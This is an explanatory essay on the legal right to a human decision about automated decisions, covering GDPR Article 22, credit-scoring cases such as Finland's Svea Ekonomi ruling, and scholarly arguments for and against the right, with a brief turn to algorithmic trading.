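# The right to a human decision: automated decisions about people, and what the right means for finance and algorithmic trading

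## What a right to a human decision is

A right to a human decision is a person's legal claim to have a human, not software alone, make a consequential decision about them, or remake it if they ask. The best-known version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Lending is the usual example. In *When an algorithm decides on the loan* (2023), BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, reported that some banks had fully automated their instalment loans and could approve or reject applications within a few minutes.

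### From data to outcome

In July 2015 a Finnish man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. When he asked why, the company first said that it did not have to justify the decision, and then that the decision was based on a rating from an outside scoring service. *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, by the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, describes how the refusal came about. The case shows the parts that most automated decisions share.

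The process starts with data. Svea Ekonomi had its own customer records, a national register of payment defaults and the outside score. Neither the records nor the register showed any missed payment by this man, and the company did not ask about his income. The only other data it had was the score, which the scoring service had calculated from his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue.

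A model turns data of this kind into a number. The Finnish model used population statistics to find what share of each group had a poor credit history, and awarded points accordingly. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. Banks more often use logistic regression, according to BaFin, and fit it to past loan applications and their results. Each characteristic of the applicant (x₁, x₂ and so on) gets a weight (b₁, b₂ and so on), and the model adds up z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …. The formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) then converts the sum into a probability of default. The GDPR calls this step profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their economic situation or reliability.

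The resulting score doesn't have to be a probability. SCHUFA, a credit agency whose scores very many German banks use, now issues scores from 0 to 999 points, with higher scores for better credit, according to the law firm PwC Legal.

A score has no effect until a lender applies a threshold to it. Suppose a lender earns 50 euros if a borrower repays a loan and loses 950 euros if the borrower defaults. At a default probability of p, the expected gain is 50(1 − p) − 950p, which is above zero only if p is below 5 per cent. A lender that earned 100 euros on the same loan would break even at about 9.5 per cent. The first lender would therefore refuse an applicant with a 7 per cent risk and the second would accept them, even if both used the same data, model and score.

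An automated decision can set the terms of a loan as well as approve or refuse it. The Icelandic bank Íslandsbanki does this for online loans to personal borrowers, according to its page *Automated decision making*. Its assessment uses income, living expenses, debts and payment history, which is much more information than the Finnish lender considered.

The Finnish applicant would have passed if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish. In 2018 the country's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled that the refusal was multiple discrimination, prohibited the practice and backed the order with a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. The EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* records a separate finding by the Finnish Data Protection Ombudsman that the company's online credit service made automated decisions of the kind covered by Article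 22. A clerk who applied the same points by hand would have discriminated just as much. The right to a human decision addresses a different complaint, that nobody looked at this man's application before the company refused it.

### Where people already act

People had nonetheless shaped that refusal at almost every stage. They chose the four characteristics and decided that group statistics could stand in for a credit history, and somebody at the lender set the score an applicant had to reach. People also shape decisions in better-run systems. In its non-binding guidance on consumer and mortgage credit, *L'évaluation de la solvabilité dans le cadre de l'octroi de crédit* (2026), the French data protection regulator, CNIL, tells lenders not to take data from social networks, and to use an applicant's *département* of residence only if they can show that a particular geographical strategy requires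 it. A lender's staff have to make and document that choice, and other staff define the scoring models. The scoring tool then returns one of three messages: accept, reject, or examine further.

That last message brings in an employee before the applicant gets an answer. This arrangement is commonly called a human in the loop, meaning that a human must act before an automated output takes effect. BaFin found it throughout German building finance, where bank employees check the data and the value of the property even when the bank sends its decision within minutes. In instalment lending, BaFin found that employees mostly took no part except with new customers, and even then they could be doing no more than recording the credit rating and entering the loan conditions in the contract.

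*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) argues that no decision is free of human involvement. Engineers choose the type of model and select, clean and label the training data, which record what people did, including their prejudices. Others maintain the system once it runs. If the phrase "based solely on automated processing" in Article 22 meant that no human had taken any part, it would describe no existing decision. Huq allowed that this could change as software takes over more of the engineering. Even then, a lender would still have to decide whether to base loans on a score and how much risk to accept.

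On Huq's account, then, the dispute is about when a human acts, not whether one does. The engineer who calibrated a model years ago made a choice about applicants in general, but the right requires human judgment after the software has classified a particular person. Huq compares this to the difference between rules and standards in law. A speed limit is a rule, fixed before anyone drives, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, and a court decides afterwards what it required of a particular driver. A scoring model with a threshold is like a speed limit because the threshold is set before the model scores anyone.

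This framing is more useful than the usual contrast of human and machine, but it doesn't settle whether the later human should reconsider the merits or only check that the procedure ran properly, or why the timing should matter at all. Huq warns that without a reason for the timing to matter, the right comes down to "something like an aesthetic preference". The Finnish case suggests where an answer might start, because a person handling the application could have asked the applicant what he earned, and the designers of the points system could not.

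### Three forms of the right

Laws can involve that later human through a ban, an opt-out or a review, and the choice among these largely determines who has to act first.

A ban forbids an organisation to issue certain decisions by software alone, whether or not anyone complains. The applicant does not need to know the law, or even that software is in use. *Explaining automated decision-making*, by the trade journalist Rijo (2026), notes that the European data protection authorities' joint working party read Article 22 as a ban. Under a strict ban, an employee of Svea Ekonomi would have had to consider the Finnish application before the company refused it. But the file held only the score and a clean payment record, so the employee could have added little without asking for more information.

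An opt-out leaves automation as the default but lets a person choose a human decision beforehand. Huq reads the wording of Article 22 alone, a "right not to be subject to" certain decisions, as an opt-out. An opt-out suits people who know an automated decision is coming and are willing to wait for a human one, both of which are unlikely at an online checkout. BaFin observed in 2023 that banks did not tell customers when they used machine learning to process a loan application, and customers who do not know that software will decide have no reason to opt out.

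With a review, the automated decision stands until the person affected asks a human to reconsider it. The GDPR calls this human intervention, and Article 22 requires it as a safeguard when a contract or the person's consent is the ground for allowing a solely automated decision. CNIL recommends that lenders tell applicants, as soon as they receive an application, that they can ask for a re-examination if they are refused. It also recommends that applicants then be able to comment on their finances, perhaps in an interview, in person or remotely.

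Staff see only the cases that people bring back, so review is the cheapest form for a lender but does nothing for people who accept a wrong refusal. Applicants who don't know why they were refused can request a review, but they have little idea what to argue. In *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the HmbBfDI, Hamburg's data protection authority, announced a fine of 492,000 euros against a finance company whose software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit. The customers had asked for reasons, and the company had not answered them adequately.

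### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

European law has contained something like this right since France's data protection law of January 1978. The final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), has separate clauses for courts and for other decision-makers. No court decision that involved an assessment of human behaviour could rest on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. For administrative and private decisions, the law forbade such processing only as the *seul fondement*, the sole basis. Summaries of the law tend to blur this distinction. Huq describes the clause on administrative decisions as an extension of the same rule, and Rijo puts the word "solely" into the rule for courts, where the French text does not have it.

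A bank could comply with the 1978 law by having an employee weigh the profile along with other factors, but a judge could not, because the law barred courts from basing a judgment on the profile at all. The rule for courts still applies, as Article 47 of the French law, which a later ministerial reply in the Assemblée nationale confirms. The 1978 law also gave everyone a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

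Huq could find no application of the French rule to machine learning, and judged that it had had little effect in practice. The history of credit scoring qualifies that judgment somewhat. The CNIL, which the same law created, issued decisions on statistical scoring in 1980 and 1988, according to the justice minister's 2002 reply to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 4775*. In 1998 it tried to keep applicants' nationality out of credit scores. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled that attempt in 2001 because it considered nationality relevant to the risk. The minister's summary adds that using nationality did not lead to refusals without an individual examination. The expectation that a person would examine each file thus counted in favour of a contested input to the score, and a right to a human decision can have this effect without anyone intending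 it.

Article 15 of the European Union's Data Protection Directive, adopted in October 1995, obliged member states to create a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing of data intended to evaluate certain personal aspects". The article followed the French clause on administrative and private decisions, not the stricter one on courts. Directives work through national legislation, and countries implemented the article differently. Italy, for example, banned exclusively automated processing in judicial proceedings but gave people only a right to object to automated decisions by private bodies. The right had little effect in practice. Huq cites a single German judgment that touched on it, which found that credit scoring was outside its scope.

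The GDPR, which the EU adopted in April 2016, replaced the directive and has applied since 25 May 2018. It binds companies and public bodies directly and carries heavy fines. Article 22 kept the word "solely" and expressly mentioned profiling. Neither text came with much justification. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave has suggested that the drafters of the directive's Article 15 feared that automation would shrink the role of people in important decisions. Huq calls this a tautology because it repeats that humans should decide without giving a reason.

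### Decisions about people and orders to a market

The right has always concerned decisions about an identified person. In algorithmic trading, by contrast, a program sets the terms of orders, such as their timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention. A program that offers to buy 1,000 shares at up to 20 euros each has evaluated prices. It usually has no information about who will sell, and it has not scored or refused that seller.

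People also choose the data and set the limits in trading, so Huq's question about timing applies there too. A trader might approve each order, fix limits in advance or step in once something has gone wrong. But no one in trading is in the position of the man in Finland, who could ask the company to reconsider his application.

Automated portfolio management lies between the two. The customer is a known person, and BaFin notes that investors choose the service knowingly, often because it costs less, whereas borrowers may not know that software is assessing them. But each purchase the program makes for that customer enters the market as an ordinary order. When such an order is a mistake, there is no personal file on the other party to the trade for a human to reopen, and the practical questions are who at the firm could have stopped the order and who is responsible for the loss.

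## The case from what is owed to the person

Even if the man whom Svea Ekonomi refused had been likely to default, making the refusal correct, he could still have objected that no person had considered his application. Some defenders of the right think this objection is justified because an organisation owes certain things to the people it makes decisions about, whatever the result. They appeal to dignity, a chance to be heard, reasons, and judgment by an equal. Each argument has to show why only a human, acting after the software has classified the person, can provide what is owed.

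### Dignity

The argument from dignity starts from the premise, which goes back to Kant, that nobody may treat a person merely as a means to an end. The second premise is that an organisation does this when it leaves a consequential decision about someone to software, because the software processes data and never deals with the person as a person. The conclusion is that the organisation must have a human decide.

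German constitutional law gives the first premise great weight. Huq recounts that in 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court invalidated a provision that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances. The court objected to the state treating people as objects while depriving them of their rights.

Scoring a loan application is very different from shooting down a plane, so most of the dispute concerns the second premise. Huq doubts that people always feel more respected by a human. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, an official may rank someone within minutes, discuss their failings in public and take a dislike to them. An impersonal process avoids this. Huq also thinks "dignity" is too vague to decide the matter, and cites a 2011 survey that found US Supreme Court Justices using the word in five different senses.

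The international lawyer Shany, in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, gives the word a more definite meaning by tying it to rank. On this account, whoever can decide another person's fate ranks above them. Handing that power to a machine may therefore suggest, "at least in the eyes of some", that machines rank above people. A right to opt out, or to have a human hear a challenge to the decision, reaffirms the person's standing. Huq's example of the welfare office doesn't answer this argument, because even a rude official is human. A better answer is that the lender holds the power, since it chose the model and the threshold and can change both. A refused applicant is therefore subject to the lender, just as they would be if a clerk had turned them down.

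In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, the legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) defend human judgment, arguing that decisions about people call for emotional and moral judgment as well as prediction, and that machines handle emotional and moral judgment badly. Emotions can mislead, but Solove and Matsumi, following the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, think they also make people aware of what is valuable. Software gives more weight to what can be counted, and databases tend to record what people did but not why.

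Solove and Matsumi doubt, for example, that software can balance the aims of university admissions and still make exceptions. Admitting students by grades and test scores alone would be consistent, but most universities also want a varied class and some room for applicants with unusual experience. In criminal sentencing, a program can try to predict whether someone will reoffend, but it cannot settle how much that risk should add to the sentence. Huq is closer to Solove and Matsumi here than his general scepticism suggests. They quote his statement that machine decisions are not presently appropriate where ethical or normative questions arise.

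The point about counting fits a credit score built from a few fixed characteristics, but it fits newer systems less well, because a language model can read both the figures on a form and an applicant's letter about a missed payment. The point about sentencing is harder to dismiss, since somebody has to decide how much a risk should matter. But legislators, or a lender's managers, can decide that in advance for everyone. A human has to look at the individual case only if the right weights vary in ways that nobody can write down beforehand, as Solove and Matsumi believe they do in admissions. They don't propose human review as the remedy, because they think people often perform badly when they check an algorithm's output. Their argument supports keeping some decisions away from software altogether more than it supports human review after a refusal.

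### Being heard

The argument from participation starts from the premise that anyone with a stake in a serious decision is entitled to take part in it, even if taking part won't change the outcome. Nobody can take part in a decision that software makes alone, because there is no one to address. The conclusion is that a human must decide, or at least listen before the decision becomes final. In support of the first premise, Huq quotes the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argues that people need to explain and justify their actions, and that losing the opportunity to do so denies their self-worth.

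Huq looks in American law for a right to participate for its own sake and finds little of it. The nearest thing is the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which lets criminal defendants represent themselves even if this gets them no better result. But most defendants use the amendment to choose a lawyer to speak for them, and those who represent themselves must follow formal rules that they may not understand. Legislatures and agencies also routinely change people's rights without hearing from each person affected. Huq treats legal practice as a rough guide to how important an interest is, and concludes that participation for its own sake is not important enough to justify a new right. He adds that people may stop wanting a human listener, and that the next generation may find ordinary what now seems dehumanising.

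American practice is less favourable to Huq than this suggests. It requires no hearing for general legislation, but it can require one when officials deprive a particular person of something because of facts about that person. Huq accepts that some automated decisions in welfare and criminal justice do this. He also admits he may not have a complete answer to the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, who holds that the law can claim citizens' allegiance only if it lets them take part as morally responsible equals. However, Allan's argument is about the state, and a bank does not claim its applicants' allegiance.

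Taking part can also change the outcome, because people know things about themselves that a file omits or gets wrong. Huq takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error emerged only when one conscientious person looked into it.

Huq finds the case troubling but argues against basing a general right on it. People whom the software refused correctly, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors, will appeal too. A reviewer can't easily tell them from people like Catherine, whom it refused wrongly, and Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. He also argues that new facts are irrelevant where the law has fixed in advance which facts count.

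This last argument doesn't apply to Catherine Taylor, because she wasn't asking for an exception. The information about her was false, and a fixed list of relevant facts doesn't protect people if the facts on it are wrong. Huq's worry about who appeals is more serious, because a right that people must invoke will help confident and well-informed people most. Organisations can reduce this problem by telling everyone how to object, as CNIL recommends for credit, but they can't eliminate it.

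It is also unclear why the listener has to be human. A clerk can refuse an application without speaking to the applicant, and a program can ask for the applicant's side of the story and take it into account.

### Reasons that a person can dispute

Anyone who imposes a serious disadvantage on another person owes them an explanation they can understand and challenge. If software cannot give one, a human must make the decision. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whom Huq quotes, describes giving reasons as a way to show respect and open a conversation.

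Huq points out that human decision-makers often give no reasons either. Police officers stop people in the street, trial judges overrule objections to evidence, and the US Supreme Court declines to hear appeals, typically without explanation. In his view, a state could not perform its basic functions if it had to explain every such act.

Huq then questions whether human decisions are any easier to understand. Scientists have no generally accepted theory of how thought arises in the cortex, and people often cannot say how they reached a conclusion. People still manage to deal with others by attributing beliefs and motives to them, and they are right often enough for this to work.

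An investigator can test a model by changing one input, such as the Finnish applicant's gender, and running it again to see whether the result changes. That test is hard to carry out on a loan officer. Designers can also choose a model that is easy to interpret, or build a simple approximation of a complicated one, so a lender that cannot explain its model may be at fault.

A disputable reason is a ground that the decision-maker will defend, and will give up if it turns out to be false. It differs from the causes of a decision, which are all that the discussion so far has covered. Suppose a loan officer cites a missed payment and the applicant produces the receipt. The officer should reconsider because the ground was false, whatever went on in the officer's brain. Huq argues that automated decisions rest on reasons too, which people supplied earlier when they chose the data and the purpose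 of the model. But those are reasons for having the scoring rule. They don't show whether the lender applied it to the right facts, or give the applicant anyone to raise the matter with.

The argument from reasons therefore supports a duty to explain, and a duty to have someone with authority respond when the explanation fails. It doesn't show that a human must have made the original decision. A human clerk could also refuse to explain a decision, as Svea Ekonomi did at first.

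### Judges who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the American law professors Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) make the argument that depends most directly on the decision-maker being human. Their ideal is role-reversibility, where the person who judges could be in the place of the person judged. A juror, for example, can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of God go I". In a democracy, this makes judgment a form of self-rule, because citizens submit to decisions by people who are exposed to the same treatment. Machines are not exposed to it, so the professors conclude that humans must keep at least some kinds of judgment until machines can also be defendants. Their model case is the criminal jury trial.

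Henderson and Brennan-Marquez say that the argument holds even if machines become better than people in every measurable respect, so pointing to lower error rates does not refute it.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters only because of what it achieves. If AI judges could achieve the same ends another way, role-reversibility might be necessary only for human judges. Suppose, for example, that its purpose is to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never accept themselves. A program has no comfortable position to protect, and the legislators who set its rules could be bound by them like everyone else.

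In a follow-up, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) think mercy is an end that machines cannot achieve, even in principle. They trace mercy through Aristotle and Seneca and regard it as central to a humane legal system. Someone who could be in the defendant's place is more likely to show it.

Huq had already rejected mercy as a basis for the right, because mercy is discretionary, so nobody is entitled to it, and because it has become scarce even in criminal justice, where the case for it is strongest. The two positions are partly compatible, since a society may have good reason to keep human judges so that mercy remains possible, even though no defendant can demand it. That argument is about the design of courts and is weaker for lenders. The employee who refuses a loan could well be refused one elsewhere, but a credit decision is not an act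 of self-government, and applicants mostly want a correct assessment rather than forgiveness.

### Whether it could become a human right

Lawmakers have acted before philosophers have agreed on these arguments. Shany (2023), in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, studied how supporters of new human rights have justified them and identified three elements: moral claims, analysis of the problem the right would address, and appeals to broad political support. Shany calls these criteria mostly descriptive, since they record how people have argued for new rights, not how they should argue.

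The right to a human decision has a strong moral case. Shany's *From digital rights to international human rights* lists the concerns about automated decisions that lawmakers have raised in support of it, including arbitrariness, discrimination, lack of accountability, exclusion of the person affected, and a lack of empathy that offends human dignity. Shany links these concerns to values that existing human rights protect, such as due process and equality.

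The analysis of the problem, which Shany says involves weighing costs against benefits, is thinner. The views he reports from lawmakers are mainly concerns about how fast AI is developing, how widely organisations use it and how uncertain its effects are, with particular worry about facial recognition in policing and predictive tools for judges. These concerns may be enough to justify caution, but they aren't a comparison of a human decision with other remedies.

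Shany himself finds the element of political support weak, because lawmakers tend not to claim that many different countries back the right. He expected this to change. By December 2023, 31 states had ratified the Council of Europe's updated data protection convention, which contains a version of the right, although 28 of them were European and the convention needed 38 ratifications to take effect. An African Union convention with a similar provision had come into force that June. Shany concluded that the right was well on its way to recognition.

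That is a prediction about law, and it could come true even if all of Huq's objections are sound. A descriptive test can show that the right resembles rights states have already accepted, but not that the moral claims behind it are correct.

In a later essay on human-to-human interaction, Shany asks whether people might also claim a right to a human nurse, tutor or call-centre agent, where no one is making a formal decision about them. He adds that not every personal preference deserves to become a right, and that many people may prefer a machine. In *How far can you go?*, Shany (2025) asks whether courts could find the right to a human decision in existing treaties, as part of a broader right to algorithmic fairness and transparency. In 2023 he had thought it hard to connect the right to a human decision with privacy or due process, and said it would have to be a new human right. But new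 treaties take a long time to conclude, and courts have stretched old ones before, for example by reading protection against air pollution into the right to privacy in the home. Shany is concerned with how far judges can go before they are rewriting a treaty rather than interpreting it.

The legal scholar Adams-Prassl is much less hopeful in *The Right to a Human Decision*. He examines the aims behind the right in Article 22, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it has failed on all of them. He argues that the law should foster human agency rather than protect human decisions as such, with people involved "before, after, and above the loop". He wants additional or alternative legal mechanisms for people to frame and contest automated decisions, rather than a general right to a human in the loop.

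Much of the case for being heard and for receiving reasons would still hold after this change, because neither depends on a human having made the first decision. The argument from role-reversibility would be harder to sustain, because Brennan-Marquez and Henderson care about who passes judgment, and a right to contest a machine's judgment still leaves the machine as the judge.

### What people regard as fair

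Several of these arguments rely on claims about how people experience automated decisions, which researchers can test. Huq cites an early study by Binns and colleagues, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), in which some people thought it was inherently unfair for an algorithm to make an important decision from past data.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in the United States. In the first, each participant read one of three stories, in which a man called John Smith was denied a refund for a 2,500-dollar camera, denied bail on a drugs charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether Smith had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow the reasoning. This made eight versions of each story, and Smith lost in all of them. When an algorithm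 decided after a hearing, Smith spoke to a computer that transcribed his words as input for the algorithm.

Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer. But a hearing raised the ratings of both kinds of judge, and an algorithm that offered a hearing or understandable reasoning could match a human who did not. Participants' beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than their beliefs about whether Smith had a voice or the judge understood him. This is awkward for the argument from participation, because it suggests that people favoured human judges largely because they expected them to do the job better.

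People sometimes prefer algorithms to human decision-makers. In *Ruled by robots*, an online experiment reposted in 2024, over 60 per cent of participants chose an algorithm over a human to make decisions about redistribution. Concern about human bias did not explain the choice. Yet participants viewed human decisions more favourably, and their ratings depended mainly on their material interests and ideas of fairness.

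Research from 2026 has concentrated on decisions that combine humans and AI. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated decisions by AI judges as significantly less fair than those by human judges, in both the procedure and the treatment of the parties. They viewed decisions made by a human and an AI together much as they viewed purely human ones.

The larger study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), reports two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration with 7,651 participants. The decision-maker was a human, an algorithm, or a human with an algorithm's recommendation. NJB's notice for a seminar on the research, which has the same title, adds that the human's review was sometimes thorough and sometimes brief. Putting a human in charge of the final decision closed the fairness gap even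 when that person scrutinised the case only minimally. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

These results count against basing the right on a preference for humans. If majority preference were enough, the redistribution experiment would support a right to a decision by machine. The finding about brief review is more damaging, because most participants were satisfied by a human who barely looked at the case. Such a human provides almost nothing of what a person is owed under the arguments from dignity, participation or reasons. A law could satisfy the preference merely by requiring a human to sign the decision.

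Preferences still matter for the form a right should take. People obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, as the 2022 robot court study notes, so a court or public agency has a practical reason to offer human decisions where confidence in software is low. The result for Black liberals shows that an average can hide people who remain unconvinced. Some people want a human and others would choose the machine, so their preferences favour an opt-out over a ban, which would impose a human on everyone.

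## The case from accuracy, individual treatment and wider effects

If humans decided more accurately than machines, as participants in the robot court experiments tended to assume, a right to a human decision would protect people from mistakes. This argument doesn't depend on settling what dignity requires. Defenders of the right also argue that people deserve individual judgments rather than statistical ones, and that automation does harm beyond the case being decided.

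### Accuracy

Huq notes that the US Supreme Court has avoided recognising a personal right to a true verdict, even in criminal cases. It asks instead for procedures that keep the risk of error acceptably low across all cases. He therefore treats a claim to accuracy as a claim about error rates, and he thinks machines will often have lower ones than people. People rely on misleading shortcuts, and their decisions vary for no good reason. He cites a study of American asylum cases in which the relevant facts explained only about a third of the outcomes. Another study estimated that machine forecasts could cut reoffending among people released after domestic violence arraignments from 20 to 10 per cent.

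Insisting on human judgment can also lead to worse results. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes. It went back to having people choose where to look, and found far fewer.

Huq makes exceptions for decisions where there are too few past cases or the outcome can't be measured. Critics of criminal risk tools say, for example, that no good measure of a propensity to violence exists. He also thought machine learning was poorly suited to questions about causes, though he expected that to change, perhaps within a decade. These exceptions are little help to a refused borrower, because lenders have long records of past loans and can easily see who defaulted.

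Finally, he argues that the law should push institutions to improve, and that a right to replace a faulty model with a clerk may weaken their incentive to fix the model.

All this compares a human alone with a machine alone, but a right to review combines the two. The combination could be more or less accurate than either alone, and only measurements of real reviewers can show which. Accuracy may therefore justify human review of particular decisions, but it can't justify a general right before there is evidence.

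### Individual judgment

Svea Ekonomi refused its applicant because of statistics about groups he belonged to. Many people think a decision about someone should rest on that person's own conduct or merits, and Huq sees this idea behind the GDPR's explicit mention of profiling. In *Analog Privilege* (2024), the legal researcher Lévesque describes two harms of this kind: automated systems strip out context for efficiency, and because they learn from the past, they leave people little room to change.

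Huq replies that humans generalise too. A loan officer who turns down applicants with unstable jobs is relying on a statistical pattern without putting a number on it. Software can use an applicant's own payment history.

He then grants, for the sake of argument, that only humans have individual evidence. Even so, he sees no obvious objection to using statistics for predictions. Legislators require seat belts and vaccinations based on evidence about whole populations, and he asks why the same kind of evidence should not support a prediction about one person.

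Findings about the past are harder for him. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out of the room, believes the screen is blue because of those odds. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. If the screen was in fact another colour, the owner was merely unlucky, but the friend may have poor eyesight. The owner's evidence, unlike the friend's, would have been the same whatever colour the screen was. This matters for punishment because, if officials penalise people on evidence that would look the same whether or not they broke the rule, the penalty gives nobody a reason to keep it.

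Huq doubts that this supports an individual right, because deterrence is the state's interest and most official uses of machine learning are predictions. But he mentions blame only in passing, and blame falls on the individual. Suppose a bank closes an account because the customer's transactions resemble those of fraudsters. The customer is accused of something specific and has a strong interest in somebody finding out whether it happened. Even then, the customer needs evidence about the event, which software might also be able to gather.

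A loan refusal rests on a forecast rather than an accusation, and the Finnish applicant's best complaint was that the forecast used so little information about him. Each relevant fact that a lender adds, such as income or existing debts, narrows the group with which the model compares the applicant. But a lender can only treat people more individually by learning more about them, and Lévesque also counts intrusive data collection as a harm of automation.

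### Errors repeated at scale

A faulty lending model can harm more people than an unfair loan officer, who affects only the applicants they handle. The model repeats its error for every similar applicant, and if several lenders buy it, applying to another of them doesn't help. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms.

The most detailed evidence comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, covers about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that all used the screening company pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model compared their play with that of people already in the job. On average the models recommended against 41.8 per cent of applications, and a human was unlikely to consider those further.

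Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent failed at all ten. If every application had independently carried the average chance of failing, about one in 6,000 would have done so. This comparison is rough because some positions are harder to get than others, but Bommasani and colleagues also found more complete failures than would be expected by chance. They found no such pattern in an earlier experiment, in which other researchers had sent 83,000 applications to large American firms.

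The team then ran every applicant through every model. At least one model recommended each applicant, so by pymetrics' own standards nobody was unsuited to every position. But a person would have had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, MIT researchers Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics have misunderstood the problem, because a shared algorithm changes who misses out but not how many people do. Suppose three candidates compete for two jobs, and every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders, and a given candidate comes last in two of them. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 combinations, and the candidate ends up jobless in 12. The risk is one in three either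 way, because two jobs always leave one person without. The paper extends the argument to credit, since lenders have roughly fixed amounts to lend.

Lending fits this argument less well than hiring does. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if every firm accepts anyone above a set score, separate algorithms will let more people through than a shared one. Many lenders do roughly this, because lending above the break-even risk loses money on average, however much they have left to lend. Suppose two such lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of good payers. Both will refuse the same 10 per cent if they share a model, but only 1 per cent of good payers will fail at both if the lenders' errors are independent. The drawback of independent errors is that bad payers also get a second chance. Errors are also rarely fully independent, since both human and algorithmic decision-makers tend to share information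 and make similar mistakes.

The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that a system that always picks whoever looks best never finds out about the people it passes over. In their simulations, groups that learned independently identified the better of two options more often than one large group that shared all its information. The problem is familiar in credit, where a refused applicant cannot show that they would have repaid, so the lender's mistaken refusal never appears in its data.

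Human reviewers who disagreed with the model and with each other would break up this pattern, but so would granting loans to a few refused applicants at random. Hedden and Raghavan note that even a little randomness can supply the missing information, and that combining many algorithms into one can work better than using them separately. Repeated error is a good reason for variety among decision-makers, but that variety does not have to come from humans.

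### Power and human attention

Machine learning needs large stores of data and computing power, so it suits organisations that already have more power than the people they deal with. Huq shares this concern but doubts that an individual right would help. To be effective, separate individuals would have to use the right in ways that added up to collective pressure, and past experience makes him doubt they would. American criminal defendants have had extensive procedural rights for half a century, but officials have found other ways to exert pressure. Internet users give up lasting privacy for small immediate rewards. Huq would rather break up concentrations of power directly, or share out the gains from prediction.

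He answers other arguments from wider effects similarly. Requiring a human makes each decision more expensive, which may usefully limit the use of armed drones but is less obviously useful for welfare payments. Human discretion also keeps the law open to revision, but a political system can allow for correction elsewhere. Throughout, he objects to leaving a problem that affects everyone to the individuals who choose to bring claims.

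Lévesque defines analog privilege as the unearned ability to bypass AI and receive personal treatment from a human. One of her examples is software that predicts child mistreatment. It flags poor families who use publicly funded mental health services, while richer parents who pay private therapists for the same conditions never enter the data. On social media, some high-profile users get human review while everyone else deals with automated moderation. For Lévesque, the privilege lies in being able to choose, because avoiding software is not always an advantage. Frequent travellers, for example, pay to use automated border gates.

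She accepts that AI may still be fairer than the human process it replaces. American child-welfare investigations were already skewed, covering 53 per cent of Black families and 28 per cent of white ones. She also thinks poor litigants are better off with mediocre legal software than with no help, even if wealthy opponents gain more by hiring lawyers who use AI.

A legal right could extend this privilege to everyone. An opt-out or a review might do less to achieve this than a ban, since the people who know how to ask for one may well be those who already escape automation. But no law can easily guarantee equal attention, and a welfare claimant may get a few minutes of an official's time where a wealthy client gets a careful lawyer.

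Of the three grounds, wider effects are the least weakened by Huq's criticism. Machines are often more accurate than people, and the demand for individual judgment is strongest for accusations about the past, which are a small part of what automated systems decide. Shared errors and unequal access to human attention would remain even if every model became more accurate on average. But one applicant's right to a human decision does little about either problem, so these harms make a better case for regulating markets and institutions than for an individual right.

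### A right to a better decision

Huq suggests replacing the right to a human decision with an individual right to a well-calibrated machine decision where machines suit the task. He uses "well-calibrated" loosely to mean that the tool does not rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards. The tool should also respect due process, privacy and equality, although he calls the idea tentative and leaves those requirements for later work. The industry standard is a weak point because it gives no protection where a whole industry uses poor data.

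In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese writes that people should have the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. He presents this as Huq's view, but it goes further than a right to a good machine, because it requires comparing the two and replacing the official with software if the software decides better. Coglianese expects that people may one day demand machine decisions as a right, particularly where they now wait years for a human one. He gives the example of eBay's automated system for disputes between buyers and sellers, whose users are apparently more likely to come back than customers who never had a dispute.

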